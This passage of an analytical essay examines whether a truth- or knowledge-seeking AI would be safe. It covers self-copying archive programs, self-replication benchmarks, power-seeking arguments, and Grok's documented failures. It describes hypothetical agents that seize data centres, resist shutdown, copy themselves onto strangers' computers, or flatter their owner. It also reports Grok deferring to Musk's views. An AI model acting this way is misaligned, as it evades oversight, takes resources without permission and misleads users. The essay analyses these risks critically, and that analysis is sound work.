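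Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. The program can avoid it by building a successor that uses a weaker theory, which the program's own theory can prove reliable. But a program that starts 100 levels above the weakest theory reaches it after 100 successors, and the last one cannot approve another successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff find technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason with certainty in a simplified world. They leave open how agents that use probabilities or have limited computing power should approve their own changes, and they consider Schmidhuber's rule for accepting a rewrite underspecified.

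One reader of the draft doubted that the work mattered, since it modeled only one of what could be billions of possible designs for an advanced AI. Yudkowsky replied that a first formal attempt at least lets people say exactly what is missing. He also compared the problem to chess, arguing that anyone who cannot say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power has not understood the game, even though the answer would not produce a practical chess program.

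Despite the theorem, a program can have good reasons to trust its successor. Mathematicians trust their colleagues without proving them reliable, and a logical inductor comes to trust its own future reasoning. But this trust is probabilistic, so risk again accumulates over a long line of successors.

### When the goal no longer fits the world

Even a flawless proof can only show that the successor will pursue the goal as its designer wrote it. Goals refer to things in an agent's model of the world, and a better model may not contain those things. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

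Suppose the archive program earns utility for each statement with intact copies on at least three machines, and its model counts any address that answers on the network as a machine. It then learns about virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and discovers that 40 of its addresses run on one physical computer. Its statements are very well protected if "machine" means an address, but if it means a physical computer, they earn nothing and one fire could destroy them all. The goal doesn't specify which meaning applies, because the old model didn't distinguish addresses from physical computers.

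De Blanc suggested that the agent find the match between its old and new models under which its actions have the most similar effects, then use that match to translate its utility function. The "machines" in the old model match physical computers better if that model predicted that machines break down independently, and addresses better if it predicted only how machines answer messages. The result therefore depends on what the old model happened to describe, which may have little to do with what the designer wanted.

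Finnveden and colleagues single out shifts in the meaning of concepts as an especially difficult source of drift. A truth-seeking agent is more exposed to these shifts than most agents because its purpose is to find better models. Orseau's ideal agent avoids the problem by starting with every hypothesis it will ever consider. A practical program has to add hypotheses over time, and each addition can change what it counts as knowledge.

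### Selection among copies

An archive that spreads by copying itself can also change without any mistake in its reasoning. Suppose some copies check every statement before they store it, while others skip the check and use the time to copy themselves. In each period, a careful copy turns into 1.5 copies on average and a careless one into 1.6. If the two groups start out equal, the ratio of careless to careful copies after 50 periods is

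(1.6/1.5)⁵⁰ ≈ 25.

There are now more careful copies than at the start, but careless copies outnumber them 25 to 1. If disk space ran out and the proportions stayed the same, only about 4% of the archives would still check anything. Even if only one copy in a thousand is careless at first, there are as many careless copies as careful ones after about 107 periods.

People could close this gap in growth rates by finding and deleting one in 16 careless copies each period, since 1.6 × 15/16 = 1.5. The careful copies could also keep up by postponing their checks and copying at full speed. But they would have a reason to keep postponing for as long as the competition continued, and a program that never checks fills its archive with the same errors as a careless one.

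Selection needs copies that differ and pass on their differences. If the rule that requires checking were copied exactly, selection could not change it, so error correction matters for goals as well as data. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) warns of the opposite case, agents that consist of a few short text files and run on a language model. Such an agent can mutate by adding a line to its own files, and it usually still works afterwards. Agents can also split and combine, so lineages have no clear boundaries. According to the post, if such agents began to spread, they would probably become better at spreading and more inclined to do it.

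Schmidhuber accepts that selection will determine which values count as good. In the interview, he argues that attempts to make all AI systems provably friendly "seem doomed". Once somebody publishes a practical recipe for a self-improving AI, users will give it many different goals, and physics and resources will determine which of them help their AI systems multiply. "The survivors will define this in hindsight," he says of which values are good, "since only survivors promote their values." One reader replied that the obvious conclusion was not to publish the recipe.

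Schmidhuber's remark is plausible as a prediction about which values will be widespread, but if it were used to define "good", whichever values won would count as good. Defining "true" the same way would cause a similar problem with the careless archives. After 50 periods, most copies would contain unchecked statements, and a program that took the majority of copies as its standard would accept them, even though they would be no more accurate than before.

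### Self-copying programs that exist

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had already issued a patch. An unknown programmer then released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. The programmer had set it to delete itself in 2004. But Welchia's search for more computers produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps and the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. The damage came from the copying itself, which the machines' owners had not agreed to. A stricter test of the worm's contents would not have prevented it, because the patch was genuine.

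Conway Research's *Automaton* (2026) comes closer to the archive program. It is open-source software that uses a language model to run an agent "without needing a human". The agent has a digital wallet and must earn the money for its own computing. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less essential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. It can edit its own code while it runs. If it does well, it creates a child agent with money, a starting instruction and its own wallet. According to the project's description, "selection pressure decides which lineages survive."

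Every child also inherits a constitution of three laws that it may not change. The highest law forbids harm, deception and unauthorised access to other systems, so it would have ruled out Welchia. The second requires the agent to earn its living by honest work. The third forbids it to misrepresent its actions and gives its creator full rights to audit it, but also requires it to guard its reasoning against manipulation by strangers.

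The constitution is thus copied exactly, while the starting instruction and the agent's description of itself can change from one generation to the next. COAI Research's *Position*, a critique of the project, objects that an agent can inherit a text without following it. Words such as "harm" and "genuine value" require judgment, and an agent about to run out of money has a reason to interpret them in its own favour. COAI Research wants someone independent to check how each child behaves before it starts to operate. *Position* reports no tests of Automaton itself and says that current versions probably cannot cause serious harm. But its concern fits how selection works, because customers' payments show that someone wanted the work, not that the agent did it honestly. If dishonest agents earn slightly more, they will have more children, even though each child inherits the law against dishonesty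 unchanged.

Government researchers have measured how close language models are to copying themselves without help. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a benchmark covering 20 kinds of task that self-replication would require. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of them when it had ten attempts at each task, and on nine when the researchers used only the hardest versions. The institute concluded that models were not then a credible threat but were improving quickly. Success rates in its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

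These tests took place in controlled settings and measured what models could do when told to, not whether they would try on their own. In the RepliBench tests, the models still had trouble setting up copies that kept running reliably, the ability an archive program would need most. Models released since then are more capable, so the 2025 results probably understate what current systems can do.

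## Whether a knowledge-seeking agent would protect people

Even if a designer found a satisfactory measure of knowledge, and an agent and all its successors pursued it, the agent might still harm people during its research. Musk has argued since 2023 that such an agent would not, because people are interesting.

### The argument from interest

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI wants to understand the universe.
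2. A universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.
3. An AI that wants to understand the universe preserves what is interesting.
4. People are therefore safe from it.

He gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, whereas Mars is mostly rocks. He argued that killing everyone would free only enough material for a few more identical robots, and the AI would lose the chance to learn more from people. He did not claim that the AI would necessarily keep to its mission, and he expected people to lose control of it in any case.

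In The News' *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, Musk says only that his "intuition suggests that maximally curious AI is the safest AI". The Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *Elon Musk* reports that he did not withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. In October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would treat humanity as a valuable sample of evolution. It would watch people from a distance without trying to rule them, as if they were chimpanzees in a nature reserve, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the conversation. On 1 December, in another interview that 虎嗅网 translated, he suggested a different objective, maximising the overall freedom of action of all humanity.

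In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) makes a related argument about artificial scientists, programs that invent their own experiments. He expects them to leave for space, where they will find nearly all the matter and energy they need to build bigger AIs, and to be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. If he is right, they would have a reason to protect that civilisation and little reason to fight over the Earth.

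But an interest in origins is mostly an interest in the past. A historian of steam engines needs drawings, letters and perhaps one working engine, but doesn't need a country to still run on steam. Schmidhuber himself guesses that only specialists among the AIs will want to understand all the details.

### Interesting compared with what

Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would gain the AI only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI that valued variety could build robots that differ from each other. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten had asked in 2023 what would happen if the AI thought of intelligent lizard-people, which it would surely find more interesting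 than humans after studying humans for a thousand years.

An agent with a utility function chooses the best of all its options, so a knowledge-seeking agent would keep people only if they yielded more knowledge than every alternative. Suppose that a planet's worth of matter yields 1 unit of new knowledge a year as bare rock, 1,000 as a human civilisation and 5,000 as a set of purpose-built experiments. The agent would replace the civilisation with the experiments, even though the civilisation yields a thousand times as much knowledge as the rock.

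A geologist might also prefer Mars. What counts as interesting depends on the observer, and for a program it depends on the measure:

| What the agent maximises | Where it scores highest | What this means for people |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | In random noise | The agent could replace them with noise |
| The share of nearby facts that it knows | In an empty region | The agent gains by removing them |
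| Information gain | Where it has open questions and the means to answer them | They are worth keeping if no other use of the same resources would teach it more |
| Compression progress | Among patterns it is just able to learn, or devices with hidden seeds | They are worth studying until it has learned their patterns |

Alexander describes how an agent that seeks knowledge could end up removing people. Its goal is to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the facts that interest people. While it is weak, it behaves like an ideal explorer, uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Once it is powerful enough, it may empty the solar system, because it can be certain of every fact about a place with nothing in it. Locking the summerhouse door in Emily's garden is a small-scale version of the same strategy.

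An agent that maximises information gain would not do this, because it learns nothing from a vacuum. With the right hypotheses, it would also ignore random noise, which Alexander expects some curious agents to prefer to people. A careful choice of measure therefore prevents two of his catastrophes, but not a third, in which the most complex thing about people is how their fingerprints form, and the agent grows a trillion fingers in vats.

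### What study does to its subject

Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that their curiosity usually harms the flies. It gives them a reason to keep some flies alive, but also a reason to poison and dissect them.

An agent can usually learn more from experiments than from observation, so a knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to interfere with people. In 1950 large studies linked smoking to lung cancer, but tobacco companies disputed the cause for decades, partly because nobody could ethically assign children at random to a lifetime of smoking. An agent that valued only knowledge would have run that trial. Alexander imagines such an agent letting half of humanity flourish and making the other half suffer as a control group.

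The history of chimpanzee research does not make Musk's nature reserve more reassuring. Some scientists watched chimpanzees in the wild while others infected captive ones with hepatitis, and both groups were seeking knowledge. In 2015, the US National Institutes of Health decided to stop supporting invasive research on chimpanzees. Scientists were still interested in the animals, but they had found that they rarely needed these experiments, and many people thought it wrong to treat such a close relative this way.

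Some questions require free and healthy subjects. An agent studying what people invent when left alone would spoil the answer by interfering, but it would not need to study everyone. Halving the uncertainty about an average gains one bit and takes four times as many people. Going from a sample of 10,000 to all 8 billion people therefore adds only about 10 bits per question, and the agent would have to compare that gain with everything else it could do with the resources of the people outside the sample.

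A knowledge-seeking agent might not need living people. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations, many of them as crude as the citizens in the computer game SimCity. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the online companion to their 2025 book, that an artificial superintelligence that valued truth above all else would be lethal, because happy and free people are an inefficient means of producing truths.

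Interest in a subject also runs out. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they had learned the answer, they returned to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another page of the companion, describes an AI that wants tasty cheesecake. It uses up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe, and when further improvements become negligible, it fills the remaining galaxies with the best one. An agent whose final goal is knowledge would instead move on to the next subject, but its goal would give it no reason to protect the one it had finished studying.

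### Reasons it might spare people anyway

However, the agent might always have more to learn about people, because they keep inventing things and reacting to each other's inventions. They also react to predictions about themselves, as drivers do when they hear that a road will be jammed. A simulation that captured all of this could take more resources than leaving people alone, and one that took few resources would mostly repeat the agent's own assumptions.

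Extinction is also irreversible, and an agent that is still learning cannot foresee every question it will later investigate. Suppose that sparing civilisation means forgoing 1,000 bits of other knowledge. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that living people will one day be the only source of 10 billion bits, sparing them has an expected value of 10,000 bits, ten times what the agent gives up.

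This is a good reason for a knowledge-seeker not to exterminate people, but it does little to determine how they would live. Doctors had eradicated smallpox by 1980, yet one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still keep the virus in freezers because researchers may have more questions about it. An agent could preserve humanity in a similar way, as frozen embryos and brain scans.

A designer could instead make knowledge one value among several. Human scientists are curious, but most also love their families and obey the law. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal that cannot be the whole plan. The freedom of action that Musk proposed in December could be a second value. The outcome would then depend on the weights. If the agent's utility is the number of bits it learns plus a million times human welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will protect people until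 it finds an experiment that harms them but yields more than a million bits.

The designer could give welfare or freedom so much weight that no amount of knowledge outweighs it. People's safety would then depend on that weighting rather than on the agent's curiosity, and someone would have to define freedom. If one neighbour wants to build on a meadow and another wants to walk across it, no policy can maximize both people's freedom of action. Musk's original plan was attractive because it seemed to avoid such disputes.

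An agent could work under a rule against experimenting on people who have not consented, however much it would learn. Ethics committees likewise require a patient's consent no matter how brilliant the hypothesis. Such a rule would forbid Alexander's vivisections, but an agent that still valued only knowledge would look for ways around it, such as talking people into consenting or creating lizard-people, whom the rule does not mention.

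Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be maximally curious, and if it started vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop. An AI with curiosity as its own final goal would have a reason to resist that order, because it could learn nothing once it was switched off.

### Why inquiry calls for resources

An agent that wants to learn as much as possible has a reason to stay switched on and to acquire matter, energy and machines, because these help with almost any inquiry. Bigger telescopes collect more light, and more computers can test more hypotheses. The Large Hadron Collider is 27 kilometres around, and physicists have proposed a successor of about 91 kilometres because a larger ring can reach higher energies. Alexander jokes that a knowledge-seeking agent would take the Earth apart to build a really big particle accelerator, and Schmidhuber's artificial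 scientists go into space for much the same reason.

Musk would answer that people use very little. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an agent could take the rest and leave people their daylight. But that share is still several thousand times the power humanity uses, and it could run many experiments. The agent would give it up only if it gained something in return, so whether it left people their sunlight would depend on how much it still expected to learn from them.

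Philosophers disagree about whether agents would seek power by default. The usual argument is that power helps with nearly every goal, so we should expect a capable agent to seek it even if we do not know its goal. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some things are useful for most goals but doubts that power is one of them. David Thorstad examined several theorems that seem to support the argument and concluded that they do not show what people think they show.

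Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. He then considers an agent whose utility function is random and favours no outcome in advance, and lets it choose between two positions:

- If one position offers every lottery that the other does and some more besides, the random agent is more likely to choose it.
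- If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly would, the agent is practically certain to choose it. It will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

Free information never narrows the range, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned and act as it would have done anyway.

Real choices are rarely so simple. An agent that seizes a power station gains electricity but gives up the chance of working peacefully with the station's owners. Tarsney proves that such options cannot all be ranked by power without information about the agent's goals. He thinks the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

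Much of this doubt comes from not knowing what the agent wants, and a knowledge-seeker's goal is known. The remaining doubt is about risk. Suppose an agent can learn 1,000 bits by quiet study. If it seized a data centre it could learn 10,000, but if the attempt failed, its owners would shut it down before it learned anything. With a 5% chance of success, the attempt would yield only 500 bits on average, so the agent keeps studying. If the chance rises above 10%, it tries to seize the data centre. People who had watched it study quietly for years would have no warning, because its goal would not have changed.

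A designer could reduce this appetite by giving the agent fewer questions to answer. The information-gain agent in the maze had no use for a second computer once it had found the dispenser. But an agent with so few questions would not be trying to understand the universe.

### Whether curiosity is itself a drive for power

In these examples, power is a means to knowledge. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue for a closer link, in which a drive to reduce uncertainty leads to power-seeking even when the agent expects no reward from it.

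Empowerment measures an agent's power as the largest possible mutual information between its actions and what happens afterwards. If a robot has eight possible moves and each leads to a different recognisable result, its empowerment is 3 bits. If the robot is in a cell so narrow that every move leaves it where it was, its empowerment is zero.

Their argument is about Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. In outline:

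1. Self-AIXI's formula contains a penalty for the difference between how the agent currently acts and the best way of acting.
2. The same penalty appears in a formula for an approximation to empowerment, which equals the mutual information minus the penalty.
3. As the agent learns, the penalty shrinks to zero.
4. The agent therefore ends up maximising its empowerment and prefers positions that give it many options.

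To connect this with curiosity, Hayashi and Takahashi rewrite the agent's planning as the reduction of "free energy". This quantity, which comes from theories of the brain, combines the agent's prediction errors with the same empowerment term. An agent that reduces it tries to be surprised less and to control more.

The last step does not follow from the others. When the penalty reaches zero, the approximation equals the mutual information, but the mutual information need not have increased. The robot in the cell could have zero penalty and zero empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi present no experiments, so there is no other evidence for the step.

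In ordinary life, too, controlling something is different from learning about it. An astronomer can learn a great deal from an exploding star that she cannot influence, and a lift operator may learn nothing new from a lift he controls completely.

Hayashi and Takahashi's informal example is more persuasive. An agent has to choose between a region where it can take many actions but has only partial knowledge, and one where it can do less. If the immediate reward is the same, they expect it to choose the region with more options, because it has more to discover there. A pure knowledge-seeker would often make the same choice, but it would be choosing control for the sake of discovery, which makes power an instrumental goal again.

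### Whether an agent that learns all truths would become moral

An agent that learns all truths would also learn any truths about right and wrong, and it may then treat people well because it knows that it should, even if they are not useful to it or keeping them takes many resources. This assumes that moral truths exist and that knowing them moves any agent to act on them.

People who believe in moral truths can cite the way moral arguments change minds. Alexander describes people who believed in kindness and freedom but accepted slavery. Some noticed the contradiction and turned against slavery, which looks more like discovering a mistake than changing tastes. A truth-seeker also relies on standards, such as the rule that one ought to believe what the evidence supports. If there can be truths about what one ought to believe, it is harder to rule out truths about what one ought to do.

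On the other side, the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral facts would be unlike anything else in the universe, because just knowing them would have to give a person a reason to act. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution would have given people roughly their present moral feelings whether or not these matched any independent truth. The example of slavery is not decisive either, because a slave owner could also have resolved the contradiction in their beliefs by giving up kindness.

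Even if moral truths exist, Orseau's agent would not discover them, though it could learn everything people have thought about morality. Its hypotheses are programs that predict observations. A world where cruelty is wrong would produce the same observations as an otherwise identical world where cruelty is permissible, so no experiment could distinguish the two, and the agent has no information to gain from the question.

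The other assumption, that moral knowledge moves whoever has it, also has some support in ordinary life. If a man says that it is wrong to kick dogs but feels not the slightest reluctance to kick one, we may doubt that he means it. In 1978 the philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that morality binds every agent:

1. An agent cannot pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so it has to regard these as necessary.
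2. It must therefore claim a right to them.
3. Its only ground for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes.
4. Every other agent has the same ground, so consistency requires it to respect their freedom and well-being too.

According to Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, András Kornai considers this argument a worthwhile starting point for research on the morality of AI. It would apply to a knowledge-seeking agent because it needs working hardware and room to experiment. The weak point is the step from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs her king and knows that her opponent needs his, but she attacks it without contradicting herself.

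David Hume held in the eighteenth century that reason alone cannot give anyone a goal. Nick Bostrom applies a similar idea to AI in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version. He notes that AIXI pursues whatever its reward signal measures. He also argues that anyone who thinks some goal is incompatible with high intelligence must believe that a highly motivated society with vast resources and a million years could not build an efficient program with that goal.

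Armstrong also observes that great scientists have ranged from humanitarian to vindictive, and he names a few who did evil. One is Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's Unit 731 during the Second World War. Its doctors infected prisoners with plague and cut them open alive to study the disease. After the war, American officials gave Ishii immunity in exchange for his data.

Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be stupider, and he does not claim to have proved the thesis for every AI that people could build. The fact that intelligent agents can lack morals also does not mean that they are likely to.

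However, an agent that maximises expected utility chooses actions according to its utility function, and learning changes the probabilities it gives to outcomes but not that function. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* illustrates this with an AI that wants only titanium cubes. The AI correctly predicts that if it adopted happiness as a goal, it would be happy and would never want to change back. It still declines, because the universe would then contain fewer cubes. If it learned that making cubes was wrong, it would continue to make them.

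An AI trained on human writing has no such clean division between beliefs and goals, so moral arguments might move it as they move some people. A designer could also write the utility function to reward whatever the agent concludes is right. Alexander would eventually like an AI of this kind, one that begins with good principles and works out what they imply better than people can. But in that design people supply the motive, and the agent's knowledge only helps it act on that motive.

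The archive program has no such motive. It could find the statement "It is wrong to use other people's computers without permission", judge it 99% likely to be true, and copy it to a thousand strangers' computers to make sure it survives.

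## What happened when AI systems were told to seek truth

Orseau could give his agent a goal by writing down a utility function. Language model developers can't do this, so they reward some answers and penalise others during training, add instructions in ordinary English, and watch what the model does. xAI has tried to produce a truth-seeking system this way since 2023.

### The gap between rewarded behaviour and a goal

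Scott Alexander recalls on Astral Codex Ten that around 2010 people debated which long-term goal to give an AI as if a programmer could simply save it in a text file. But training rewards behaviour, and many different goals lead to the same behaviour. Developers who reward a system for seeming curious could end up with any of several agents that would pass every test of curiosity they gave it. One is the agent that wants to empty the solar system, and another prefers random noise to people. Alexander also describes a third, which is curious only about things that already exist. It could forbid people to have children, because it has no interest in children who don't yet exist and they would only complicate matters.

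Like the reporter in the diamond vault, a system trained for truthfulness may learn to say what its graders believe instead of what is true. It may also learn to say what the company's owner believes.

Alexander thinks the problem is no worse for xAI than for its rivals, but that xAI's plan makes a solution harder to find. Companies can quickly tell whether an AI follows orders when it does office work, so they can practise on weak systems. Curiosity is less useful in an office, so developers would get less practice with it before the stakes were high.

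Musk feared that an AI trained to be good could easily flip into its opposite, an idea known as the Waluigi effect after a villain in Nintendo's games. Alexander found little evidence for this, noting that ChatGPT refused to praise Hitler even after a series of friendly questions about other historical figures. He added that a curious AI could flip too, and come to prefer dull moon dust to interesting cities.

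### What xAI told Grok

xAI also steers Grok, its language model, with a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's message. In February 2025, users discovered that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had not asked for approval. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, he said that users should be able to see what the company asks of Grok.

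In May, xAI began publishing its prompts. According to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, the prompt for replies on Musk's social network X told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and to stick to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality".

Scepticism only helps a program that can tell which claims to doubt. Suppose newspapers are right about 95 of 100 yes-or-no claims, and a program reverses 20 of them at random. On average it reverses 19 true claims and one false one, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 77%. Reversing claims improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversed ones are false. The instruction to be sceptical gave Grok no method for finding the false claims.

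### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares report, on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, that Grok's instructions had encouraged claims "which are politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated".

xAI apologised four days later. It blamed outdated code, active for 16 hours, which had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users, and said that the fault was independent of the underlying model. The instructions it blamed included a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison looked for this line in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. The public record of what xAI had told Grok was therefore incomplete.

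Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", and that changing the prompt had not fixed faults that came from the foundation model. His remedy was to train new versions on filtered data.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the episode confirms that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI. It only partly supports their view, because a model that offends people after being told it is not afraid to offend has arguably followed its instructions. If xAI's explanation is right, most of the fault lay in what the company specified. If Musk's is right, training had also produced an unwanted tendency to please users. In either case, the prompt used willingness to offend as a proxy for truth, although false statements can offend people as easily as true ones.

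### Looking up the owner's opinion

Musk presented Grok 4 the day after the posts and said he wanted a maximally truth-seeking AI. Users soon noticed that Grok 4 searched for his opinions before answering disputed questions, such as which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

No one seems to have told Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, was that when asked a question such as "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that, as a product of xAI, it should find out what the company or Musk had said and align its answer with that. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Willison had already suggested something similar. When a question began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you", Grok gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources and set out arguments on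 both sides.

xAI also explained a second fault. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found the jokes about "MechaHitler", and sometimes gave that as the answer. Reports of its earlier failure had become its evidence about itself.

The company changed the prompt to require answers based on independent analysis. An unofficial copy, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), also says that outside sources about Grok's identity and behaviour "cannot be trusted". This instruction stops the surname problem but also tells a truth-seeking system to disregard accurate reports of its mistakes.

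Grok flattered Musk again in November 2025. *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* (Kirschenbaum, 2026) recounts that it told users Musk was a better role model than Jesus and would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk said users had tricked Grok, while others suspected that its training had made it flattering. Kirschenbaum is more concerned that Grok's replies on X are public posts that other users can like and share, so one slanted answer can reach many people who never asked the question.

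### Direct answers

xAI's own view is that Grok is more truthful because it says what its rivals avoid saying. When version 4.20 appeared in February 2026, a spokesperson said that the company had "engineered" it "to pursue maximum truth", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Musk posted comparisons with other chatbots. Asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok answered "No", and Musk praised it as the only AI that did not equivocate. Newsmax's *Musk* (2026) lists further examples, including a "No" to teaching critical race theory in schools.

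Fox's description of the screenshots complicates the claim about equivocation. ChatGPT's "short answer" was "yes", Claude also concluded "yes", and only Gemini called the matter complex. Two of the three rivals therefore gave qualified answers that were the opposite of Grok's. Answering the question requires deciding whether "stolen" covers land that changed hands under a treaty signed at gunpoint, and a one-word reply hides that decision. Judging a system on directness, like grading that rewards guessing, gives it no incentive to say that a question is unclear.

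xAI's claim of neutrality has some outside support. According to Fox, a Manhattan Institute report from early 2025 ranked Grok a close second to Gemini for least political bias. But the report predates the versions of Grok that looked up Musk's opinions or gave the answers he promoted in 2026.

### A test with 479 elections

A more recent test covered the American midterm elections of November 2026. On 21 October, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races, three times per race. Convovo told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. The prompt included the race but not the candidates, and the models could search the web.

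林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts from Convovo's published data, and Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays the results for one-sided districts:

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Answers that chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Share of these for the preferred party | 91.7% Republican | 97.4% Democratic |
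| Choices for that party in districts that strongly favour the other | 47 of 72 | 57 of 67 |

The models agreed in fewer than 10% of the races. The test measures neutrality rather than accuracy, because there is no factually correct answer to whom a person should vote for. Neither model was neutral, though xAI's May 2025 prompt had listed neutrality among Grok's core beliefs.

Grok did better than GPT on some points. Its lean was slightly weaker, and it was more likely to search for both candidates, while GPT sometimes overlooked the Republican. It was also more willing to recommend a Democrat if the Republican faced a serious scandal, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. But a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, appeared in 23%.

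Parikh then switched off web search and named the candidates in 30 of the races. GPT chose the Democrat in 24 and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. In a larger version with all 479 races, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh suggested that GPT's preference came from the model itself, whereas Grok's depended mostly on its searches and the pages it found.

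That is plausible, but the test cannot establish it. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (pieces of text) that the researchers could not see or remove. These may have contained instructions about where to search. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and that ChatGPT declines to recommend candidates. Grok's consumer app also declined, although Parikh said simple prompts could get around both refusals. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, did not comment in time.

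Grok's choice of sources also varies with the question, and it does not always favor conservative pages. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read about the Senate races and found that Grok relied heavily on the New York Times.

### Accuracy

Independent comparisons of accuracy are harder to interpret because they use different tasks and the models change quickly. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools 200 excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Grok 3 had the highest error rate, at 94% of queries, and Perplexity had the lowest, at 37%. Grok 3 is now long out of date, and the test covered only the narrow skill of identifying articles.

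Systems whose makers never promised they would seek truth above all also make many errors. In October 2026 a non-profit tested seven chatbots and AI search services on questions about the midterms. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. On those questions Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive in the test. The test did not include Grok, so it cannot show whether Grok would have done better.

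According to xAI's press release, reported in InfoCity's *SpaceXAI представил ИИ-модель Grok 4.6 для решения многоступенчатых задач* (2026), Grok 4.6 checks its own work and corrects its errors more often than earlier versions. Grok also does not always favour its owner. In November 2026, it agreed with a user who ranked one of Google's models above the competition. *Grok Is a Straight Shooter* (Anirban, 2026) reports that Google's chief executive praised the summary and that Musk replied that Grok was "a straight shooter".

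### Grokipedia

Grokipedia resembles the archive program more closely than a chatbot does, because Grok has to select what to store as well as generate text. xAI launched the encyclopedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". He wants to etch copies into a durable oxide and place them in orbit, on the Moon and on Mars, so that the collection survives any disaster on Earth.

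Grok writes Grokipedia's articles and decides which of readers' suggested corrections to accept. This process stopped working for much of 2026. Guyot (2026) reported in *Grokipedia ne répond plus* on 7 August that no article appeared to have changed since 24 April, while suggestions piled up and the company gave no explanation. The site returned in October with a new design and more than six million articles, according to TecnoAndroid's *Grokipedia è tornata online*.

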